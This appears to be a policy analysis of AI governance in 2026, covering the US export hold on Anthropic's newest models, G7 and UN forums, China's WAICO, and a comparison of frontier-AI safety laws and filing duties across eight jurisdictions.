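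The offer lasted only days. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed export controls on two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The controls covered every location outside the United States and every foreign national inside it, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to an official cited in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, and Anthropic had declined to pause the release. Anthropic called the decision a misunderstanding. It argued that the order's scope forced it to switch off both models for everyone (Fortune, 2026). Its older models stayed available.

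On 26 June the US government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies, and on 30 June it lifted the controls, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Fable 5, which Anthropic says has stronger safeguards, became available worldwide the next day. Anthropic and the government were still discussing how to extend Mythos 5 to partners abroad.

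The hold made no exception for allies, not even the other six founders of the Pax Silica coalition. Six months earlier, the founders had said they would "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack", and their definition of the stack included frontier models.

Kerry notes that Virkkunen called the hold "another wake-up call". CEPA's *US AI Export Controls Cause Furor* reports that the European parliamentarian Aura Salla warned against relying on access that a foreign government can switch off overnight. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said the decision showed that officials no longer cared about the strategy behind their own AI export programme.

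Kerry compares the episode to Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance in 2013, when Kerry was acting commerce secretary. President Obama reassured Americans that one programme did not apply to US citizens, and foreign customers concluded that it applied to them. Distrust of American technology firms lasted for years.

The search for alternatives began before the hold, which gave supporters of sovereign AI projects a better argument. The European Commission had published its plans for technological sovereignty on 3 June, and Canada had released its national AI strategy the next day. Canada and Germany had formed a Sovereign Tech Alliance earlier in the year. Kerry counted some 46 countries putting public money into about 135 sovereign AI projects in 2026.

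### "Trusted partners"

The G7 met in Évian three days after the hold began. Leaders discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban, according to three diplomatic sources in Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). One source said that delegates had raised the idea mainly with Lutnick, on the sidelines of the opening dinner. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* (2026) describes the idea as a compromise. Washington did not want to open its best models to everyone, but it could hardly shut out its allies, who wanted to use them to protect energy, water and health networks.

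The partners could have been countries or companies. If Washington trusts countries, a hospital in a country without an agreement gets no access to the models, however careful the hospital is. Trusting companies instead could mean that a Dutch bank has a model the Dutch government's own testers can't examine.

Participants also disagreed about how many countries to include. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz wanted the technology's potential to be available "for all countries", according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026), while diplomats described the scheme as a way to stop China from catching up. Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested structured access to frontier models and a chip trade that excludes China, according to a CNBC report repeated in Boston Global Forum's *Anthropic, DeepMind, and the G7* (2026).

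Once the United States had lifted the hold, there was no general ban left to exempt anyone from. In early July, Chatham House still referred to the scheme only as "talk", and warned that it would increase fears of a gap between countries with and without access. Unequal access remains a problem, as OpenAI also released its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of trusted partners, reportedly at the government's request.

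### Can access carry safety conditions?

The threat of losing access to frontier models could, in principle, supply the penalty that soft law lacks. In the strict-or-lax game, a government gains 1 by going lax, whatever its partner does. Suppose access is worth *V* to that government, and the club withdraws it from any member it catches being lax. If the club catches a lax member with probability *d*, staying strict is the better choice when *dV* is greater than 1. With *V* = 3 and an even chance of detection, *dV* is 1.5, so the government does better by staying strict.

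This assumes that a government that keeps the rules also keeps its access. Suppose instead that the supplier might cut everyone off for some unrelated reason, with probability *q*. A strict government can then expect access worth (1 − *q*)*V*, and a lax one (1 − *q*)(1 − *d*)*V*. The reward for being strict is the difference, (1 − *q*)*dV*. If *q* is 0.4, the reward falls from 1.5 to 0.9, and the government does better by being lax. An unpredictable supplier therefore has less power to set conditions, which is a good reason to think the June hold weakened American leverage even though it was a show of strength.

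*V* also depends on the alternatives, because customers become less safe if a condition drives them to a less guarded model. CEPA argues that many Chinese systems have fewer guardrails than Fable 5, would probably match its abilities within months, and are beyond American export controls. FCAI participants reported in July that some firms were already turning to Chinese models, or mixing them with American ones, when the American ones were less accessible or affordable.

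Another difficulty is that most countries that import frontier models have no frontier developers to regulate. In return for access, they can still guard chips against theft, prosecute misuse and report incidents. But the most important safety decisions concern American developers, and offering other countries access to American models puts no pressure on the US government to regulate those developers.

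So far, the conditions under discussion have concerned security. The UAE proposed a platform that would let the United States verify where advanced American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. The platform would help catch chips being shipped to an unauthorised buyer, but not show whether the models trained on those chips were safe.

Little evidence suggests that access has depended on how countries regulate AI. Foreign users lost Fable 5 and regained it within three weeks without any change in their countries' safety rules. Neither the Pax Silica Declaration nor the June statement makes access depend on such rules, and reports of the San Francisco Declaration mention no such condition. The clearest regulatory preference in these texts is for rules that encourage growth, so using access as leverage could weaken regulation.

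A more promising bargain would start with testing. Kerry wants the United States and its allies to revive safety reviews through the testing network and cover the leading models. Governments could, for example, give an institute early access to a model if it shares its results and protects the model from theft. Chatham House says that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence governments would need in a shared crisis. The bargain would require Washington to see foreign testers as helping its own security, but in June it treated them the same as other foreigners.

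### Every state: the UN dialogue and panel

The UN General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance to carry out a commitment from 2024. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first session, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 member states could attend, along with companies, researchers and civil society groups.

The sessions covered the opportunities of AI, the gap between rich and poor countries, safety, and human rights and oversight. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. Governments ranked building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The governments' priority makes sense for a country with few chips and engineers, which has little to regulate at home and whose most urgent problem is that it may have no influence over AI.

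The dialogue can't impose anything on a government, and the General Assembly has authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027. FCAI participants were divided about the first session. More than one saw it as the first real opportunity for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract. The United States sent a White House adviser, who emphasised adoption and economic growth.

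The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a three-year mandate and 40 members from all five UN regions. Its chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. In its first report, the panel estimated that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. It also found that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind.

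The panel made no policy recommendations because its chairs thought that doing so would politicise its evidence. Without recommendations, governments that disagree about regulation can more easily accept the same facts. But a delegate who reads about the lag in control methods has to look elsewhere for advice on what to do.

### China's organisation

China is building its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai in July 2026. Chinese officials present it as a way to help countries develop their own AI, not as an exclusive club.

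Its membership is narrower than its name suggests. According to FCAI participants, it has few high-level signatories, most of them from large emerging economies and few from Africa. The participants saw it more as an exercise in optics than as a set of clear commitments. Many of them come from governments that compete with China, so they are not neutral. But it has only 29 signatories, compared with the 35 that signed the American statement a few weeks earlier.

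The participants also suggested that China has done more to build capacity abroad by releasing open models than through diplomacy. A university in a poor country can already download these models without help from WAICO.

China objects to the American coalition on the same grounds. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the ten signatories an "exclusive small circle" and argues that excluding China will raise costs and slow innovation. The newspaper is defending its own country's industry, but some FCAI participants without that interest also worried that Pax Silica and WAICO together would encourage people to see AI governance as a contest between two blocs.

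### The case for admitting only democracies

Small groups agree faster. If each country had a 1% chance of objecting, as in the GPAI example, the chance of at least one objection would be 7% for seven countries, 21% for 24 and 86% for 193. The UN dialogue avoids this problem by not negotiating binding rules.

A small group can also include most of the industry. The panel estimates that the United States alone has about three quarters of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are American companies. If the G7 agreed on limits for frontier models and wrote them into national law, the limits would cover most of the world's leading developers without a UN vote.

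But this argument depends almost entirely on the United States. Countries other than the United States and China have about 10% of that computing power. The other democracies could write excellent rules together and still have few frontier developers at home to apply them to. When the United States refuses to join a text, as it did with the two Paris declarations, the other members lose most of their direct power over the industry.

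The best reason for admitting only democracies is to protect rights. Governments that lock up critics are unlikely to accept firm limits on face recognition or a citizen's right to challenge an automated decision, so any text they must agree to will tend to be vague on both. A forum of democracies can at least attempt precise rules. Yet rights can still be on the agenda when every state is admitted. The UN dialogue held a plenary session on them, while the founders of Pax Silica left them out of their declaration.

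### The case against

A democracies-only forum leaves out China's developers, whose open models people can download anywhere. In the strict-or-lax game, they would be the lax player whose partner stays strict. The stricter the forum's rules, the more customers its members' developers may lose to rivals outside it, and the harder it will be for members to keep those rules.

Universal forums don't solve this problem unless Washington and Beijing cooperate. In July, Chatham House saw "promising signs of future intergovernmental talks" between them, but thought their race made agreement on safety hard. FCAI participants doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much without US-Chinese cooperation on specific subjects, such as incidents with open-weight models or reports of risks to the financial system. The two governments could cooperate on either subject without approving of each other's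 political systems. In late November the two sides were still publicly promoting separate coalitions, and the Chinese state newspaper attacked the San Francisco Declaration ten days after its release.

The rule also excludes most of the people who will be affected by the results. A farmer in Kenya may depend on an American model that gives crop advice in Kiswahili, but the Kenyan government has no seat in the G7 or FCAI. If the model's safeguards work badly in Kiswahili, rule-makers in Washington and Brussels may be slow to notice. Kenya is a democracy, but the G7 also selects for wealth and influence.

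The label "like-minded" also loses meaning as forums admit members for reasons other than democracy. Saudi Arabia brings GPAI a large AI programme, while Qatar and the UAE can offer Pax Silica energy and capital. Each admission is defensible individually, but when "like-minded partners" agree on how to govern AI, citizens can no longer assume that those partners hold elections or that the agreement protects anyone's right to complain.

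## How far national rules have converged

By December 2026, South Korea and the seven governments in FCAI mostly described AI in similar words, and a few asked developers for similar safety documents. They agreed much less on duties that regulators can enforce. The EU and South Korea have general AI laws with penalties. In the United States, only states penalise frontier developers for breaking AI safety rules. Japan's AI act has no penalties, and Australia, Canada, Singapore and the United Kingdom appear to have no general AI statute.

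### Eight jurisdictions on five points

The table shows the rules for developers of powerful models. Several laws use the number of "operations" (calculations) needed to train a model as a rough measure of its power.

| Jurisdiction | Who is covered | Safety framework | Testing before release | Incident reports | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Goes to the AI Office under the code of practice; public summary only where needed | Required above the threshold | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
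| US (federal) | Models that the government designates for their hacking ability | No duty | Voluntary access for up to 30 days | No general duty | None |
| California | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Must publish and follow it | Developer chooses the tests and publishes a summary | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in danger | $1 million per violation |
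| New York, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in danger | $1 million, then $3 million |
| South Korea | AI businesses, with safety duties above 10²⁶ operations | No duty to publish; results of risk management go to the ministry | Risk assessment above the threshold | Must have a system for handling incidents | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
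| Japan | Anyone who develops or uses AI | No duty | No duty | Must cooperate with government inquiries | None |
| Australia, Canada, Singapore, UK | No general AI statute | Voluntary | Voluntary | No general duty | None specific to AI safety |

None of these governments requires a developer to get official approval before it releases a general-purpose model.

### The EU's two timetables

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems used in sensitive areas, such as software that ranks job applicants. In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules through a law called the Digital Omnibus. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before most of those rules would have begun to apply, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026).

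The 16-month delay applies only to standalone systems such as recruitment software, whose providers now have until 2 December 2027. High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, gets 12 extra months, until 2 August 2028. ComplexDiscovery (2026) gives both dates and reports that the AI Office's full enforcement role stayed on schedule for August 2026. The Omnibus also made some rules stricter. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists new prohibited uses of AI and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office among the changes.

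The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. If a model turns out to be dangerous, the European Commission can demand that the developer restrict or withdraw it.

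The Act leaves most of the detail to a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter write a safety framework, send the AI Office a report on each model, and normally have outside evaluators test it. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that does not sign still has the Act's legal duties but must show in some other way that it meets them. None of the international forums has a voluntary code backed by binding law in this way.

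### Washington since January 2025

President Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, now marks it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. That July, the White House published an action plan that called for fewer rules.

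Policy then changed again as models became better at hacking. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for access to advanced models before release. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of models' cyber capabilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, who may get it well before the public does. The order prohibits using this framework to create a mandatory licence or approval.

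It's unclear what officials will do with this access. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order sets no purpose for evaluation during the 30-day period beyond identifying covered models, and gives NIST, which houses the US testing institute CAISI, only a consultative role. CAISI has its own agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and the two arrangements may run in parallel. The White House completed the framework in August but still had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

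*白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai on a White House meeting with AI companies, adds that the framework covers only closed models. It also quotes Jessica Ji, a Georgetown University analyst, who doubts that the scheme is really voluntary, since a company could hardly refuse once the White House had decided that its model threatened national security. The June export controls on Anthropic's models support her view. Without a safety statute, the US government stopped a model faster than any European regulator has, but it had published no standard that the company could have met in advance.

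In September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

Congress has considered binding rules. A bipartisan House draft from June would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also require outside audits of frontier developers, but one safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, again in exchange for overriding state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Neither proposal appears to have become law by early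 December.

In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) propose licensing frontier models on the basis of independent audits. A licence would be granted automatically if the government did not object within a set time. They also argue that a new law will achieve little while the executive can bypass it with export controls, as it did in June. Their proposal would give developers more certainty, but automatic approval could let a dangerous model through if the agency were short of staff.

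### One template in three states

California's SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025, has applied since January 2026. It covers *frontier developers*, meaning those that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a company can't stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a safety framework and follow it. In the framework, the company explains how it decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. When it releases a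 model, the company must summarise its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send the state a summary of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally.

California's SB 53 doesn't define how much risk is too much, so a developer can comply by writing a lenient framework and following it. But a company that promises a test and then skips it breaks the law, which makes SB 53 considerably stronger than the promises companies made in Seoul. The penalty clause in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) names only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law without risking a fine under it.

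New York's RAISE Act follows the same model. It requires the same frameworks and transparency reports and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)).

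The differences mostly concern enforcement. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. New York also requires a large developer to file a statement about its ownership and contacts before it operates a frontier model in the state, and to renew it every two years. This is closer to registering a company than to getting a safety licence, because the office that receives the statement does not evaluate the model.

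In July 2026, Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier AI safety law. The law uses the same core template but adds a mandatory audit by an independent third party (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). It takes effect in January 2027, and the audits start a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). California's legislators considered requiring audits from 2030 but dropped the requirement before passing SB 53 (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025).

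Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). Few developers could avoid all three, so the states may set something close to a national rule unless Congress overrides them.

### Japan, South Korea and the countries without a statute

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. Like the EU's law, it has special rules for "high-impact" AI in areas such as healthcare and hiring, but its safety rules for powerful models use California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Above that level, a developer must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

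Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI and advise companies, which are supposed to cooperate. The government also writes guidelines that should be in line with international norms, so texts such as the Hiroshima code can influence Japanese policy, but the act does not fine companies that ignore the guidelines.

Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Australia proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in 2024, but its National AI Plan of December 2025 relies mainly on existing laws. Singapore has voluntary frameworks and testing tools. Britain wants international agreement before it introduces an AI bill.

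AI companies in these four countries still have to obey other laws. Canadian privacy law, for example, would apply if a chatbot leaked patients' records in Toronto. But such laws mostly deal with particular harms and don't require a developer to find out whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon.

### Filing for one model

Suppose an American company with annual revenue of $2 billion decides on 1 September 2026 to train a closed chatbot model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The company has signed the EU's code and has never trained a larger model. It releases the new model in all eight jurisdictions on 15 December.

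| Where | What it must file | With whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Notice that the model will exceed 10²⁵ operations | European Commission | 15 September |
| EU | Safety framework | AI Office | Ready by 13 October, sent by 20 October |
| EU | Model report with risk assessment and test results | AI Office | 15 December |
| EU | Summary of the training data | The public | 15 December |
| US (federal) | Nothing; it may offer the government access | Federal agencies | No deadline |
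| California | Nothing for this model | | |
| New York and Illinois | Nothing; the laws are not yet in force and the threshold is higher | | |
| South Korea | Name of a local representative | Ministry of Science and ICT | When it meets the size test for foreign companies |
| Japan | Nothing, unless the government asks for information | | |
| Australia, Canada, Singapore, UK | Nothing under a general AI statute | | |

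The European deadlines begin early because a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. The company knows this on 1 September, before training starts. The code then allows four weeks to complete the framework and five working days to submit it.

Some of the company's duties involve no filing. In South Korea, for example, it must tell users that they are dealing with generative AI and label the output. In the EU, it must appoint a representative and keep technical documents ready for inspection.

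If the US government designates the model for its hacking skills, the company can choose to give the government early access. If the company planned to release the model to trusted partners on 1 December, that access could begin no earlier than 1 November. A federal designation does not depend on the number of operations, so the model could be a "covered frontier model" under federal rules without being a "frontier model" under California's.

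Suppose the company had used four times as many operations, or 2 × 10²⁶. Under California's law, it would need a published framework and would have to publish a transparency report, including a summary of its tests, on the day of release. It would also have to send the results of its risk management to South Korea's ministry. New York's and Illinois's rules would apply from January.

Even when a model is above every threshold, the laws can treat the same event differently. If thieves copied the larger model's parameters in January 2027 and nobody was hurt, the company would have five days to send the AI Office a first report under the EU's code. California and New York would not require a report, because they count such a theft as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. If someone were injured, the company would have 72 hours to report it in New York and 15 days in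 California.

### What the thresholds miss

The American state laws set their threshold at 10²⁶ training operations rather than 10²⁵, so they could fail to cover a powerful model. A developer with good training methods could build one of the best models of its time with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

SB 53 requires a transparency report only for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a developer could release a model below that threshold without one, though it might publish one voluntarily. The EU's threshold would still cover the model if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

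The problem grows as training becomes more efficient. If developers needed half as many operations each year to reach the same ability, a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train in 2025 would take 5 × 10²⁵ in 2027. The model would be just as dangerous and still well above the EU's threshold, but California's law would no longer cover it.

Beier and MacCarthy call thresholds based only on computing power arbitrary because they do not measure risk. That is largely right, but a developer can estimate computing power before training, when it can't yet test what the model will be able to do. The federal approach of testing for a dangerous skill addresses risk more directly, but its criteria are secret and cover only hacking. A law could require tests for models above a low computing threshold and base stricter duties on the results.

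From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's threshold every year, taking into account thresholds in international standards. The legislature would have to pass any change, including a move to 10²⁵ to match the EU's threshold.

### Words, documents and duties

Rules have converged most in their wording. California and New York are not themselves members of the OECD, but their state laws define an AI model using phrases from the definition of an AI system that OECD governments agreed on in 2023, including "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical or virtual environments".

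Documentation rules are the next most similar. A frontier developer in California and a company that follows the EU's code both write a safety framework and report on each model's risks. These documents cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A company that follows both sets of rules can reuse much of its analysis, which is the kind of interoperability FCAI has recommended since 2021.

However, the two jurisdictions differ in who can read the full document. California's framework is public, though the company may remove trade secrets and security details. The EU's AI Office sees the full version, and the public may get only a summary. A filing in one jurisdiction also doesn't replace a filing in the other. California can accept an incident report made under equivalent federal rules, but its law has no such provision for reports made to the EU.

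The rules differ most in their enforceable duties, as the penalties show. For a company with $2 billion in revenue, the maximum EU fine is 3% of revenue, or $60 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, one sixtieth of that amount.

As in the strict-or-lax game, the expected penalty, *dF*, is what deters a company. Suppose the company could save $20 million by skipping a month of promised safety tests, and regulators had an even chance of catching it. The expected fine would be $30 million in the EU and $500,000 in California, so only the EU's would deter it. These figures assume the maximum fines, and California could fine the company for several violations, but the gap is too large for that to change the result in most cases.

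### Forums, the EU market and company practice

The forums seem to have had little effect on the duties that laws impose, since their members' laws are not the most alike. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom belong to nearly every forum, but none of them has a law like the EU's. California and New York have no seat in the G7 or FCAI, yet their rules are closer to the EU's code than any of those three countries' rules are. The forums do explain the shared definition, and the Seoul summit gave several companies a deadline for publishing a safety framework.

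Another possible cause of convergence is the influence of the EU market, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the "Brussels effect." In her account, companies may follow EU rules everywhere because one process is cheaper than several. Foreign legislatures may then copy those rules, sometimes because their own companies already comply.

AI safety work done for one jurisdiction can also benefit others. When a developer tests a model for biological risks for the EU and sells the same model in Canada, Canadians get some of the benefit. Companies also cite EU law in their HAIP reports as an influence on their governance. But developers can still treat Europe separately by releasing a model there later or not at all.

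Evidence for the second form is more mixed. South Korea's high-impact category looks much like the EU's high-risk one, and its parliament passed the act months after the EU's took effect. But South Korea's threshold for powerful models is ten times the EU's and matches the one in Biden's executive order. The American states chose that threshold too, and set far smaller fines than the EU. If legislators used EU law as their main model, they left out its strongest parts.

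Companies' own practice best explains the safety frameworks. Anthropic published its first in September 2023 and OpenAI followed that December, well before the EU's code or SB 53. In the findings of both SB 53 and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, legislators describe voluntary frameworks as an existing "industry best practice" and say the law is needed because not all developers report enough. Some EU influence is still possible, since the companies may have acted partly because they expected regulation.

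Company practice would also explain why the laws ask developers to set their own risk thresholds. That was the main weakness of the document companies already used, and legislators kept it when they made the document compulsory. The EU's testing requirement and Illinois's audits go further than company practice, though OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the Illinois law.

Within the United States, the similarity between state laws is also partly deliberate. According to 高, OpenAI's Chris Lehane wanted California, New York and Illinois to pass similar laws so that Congress could adopt them as the national rule. Anthropic opposes overriding state laws unless the federal replacement is at least as strong. Both companies might accept a single national standard, but they disagree about what to do if it is weak.

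Forums therefore seem to have supplied much of the vocabulary and companies the documents, while the EU added large fines that few other jurisdictions have copied.

### How domestic politics undoes agreements

The officials who negotiate abroad rarely control policy at home. An American official could help draft a shared approach to testing in 2024 under Biden's order and find a year later that the new president had revoked the order, less than 15 months after it was issued. In Canada, the proposed AI law lapsed before an election, and the new government did not simply reintroduce it.

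Elections can also bring rules closer together. The Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterms may improve the chances of a federal AI safety law. American states have meanwhile passed their own laws, though a federal statute could override them.

Governments also change rules to help their own industries. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a December executive order published in the Federal Register, presents American leadership in AI as a route to economic and security "dominance". 高 reports that the order directed the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws and raised the possibility of using federal funds to pressure states. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the threat of losing federal money may discourage a state from passing one.

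A presidential memorandum of June 2026 goes further. Tanner and colleagues report that it orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. A developer that promised abroad to restrict dangerous uses of its model might lose government contracts at home for keeping that promise.

The EU faces a similar conflict. Its legislators postponed the high-risk rules within eight months of the Commission proposing the delay, which shows that even binding law can change quickly when governments worry about competitiveness. They also had a practical reason, because the technical standards were late.

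Regulators also need staff to enforce what legislators pass. EU countries had until August 2025 to name the authorities that enforce the AI Act. Governments were still presenting their work on appointing these authorities when their representatives met in November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). 高 reports that no single official was in charge of the American federal framework when companies met at the White House in August.

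New York has tried to avoid this problem by making large frontier developers pay the running costs of its new office, in shares that the state sets. The money gives the office a better chance of hiring people who can understand a safety framework, but it still has to compete for them with the companies it supervises. New York's law also doesn't let the office reject a framework on the grounds that the company has accepted too much risk.
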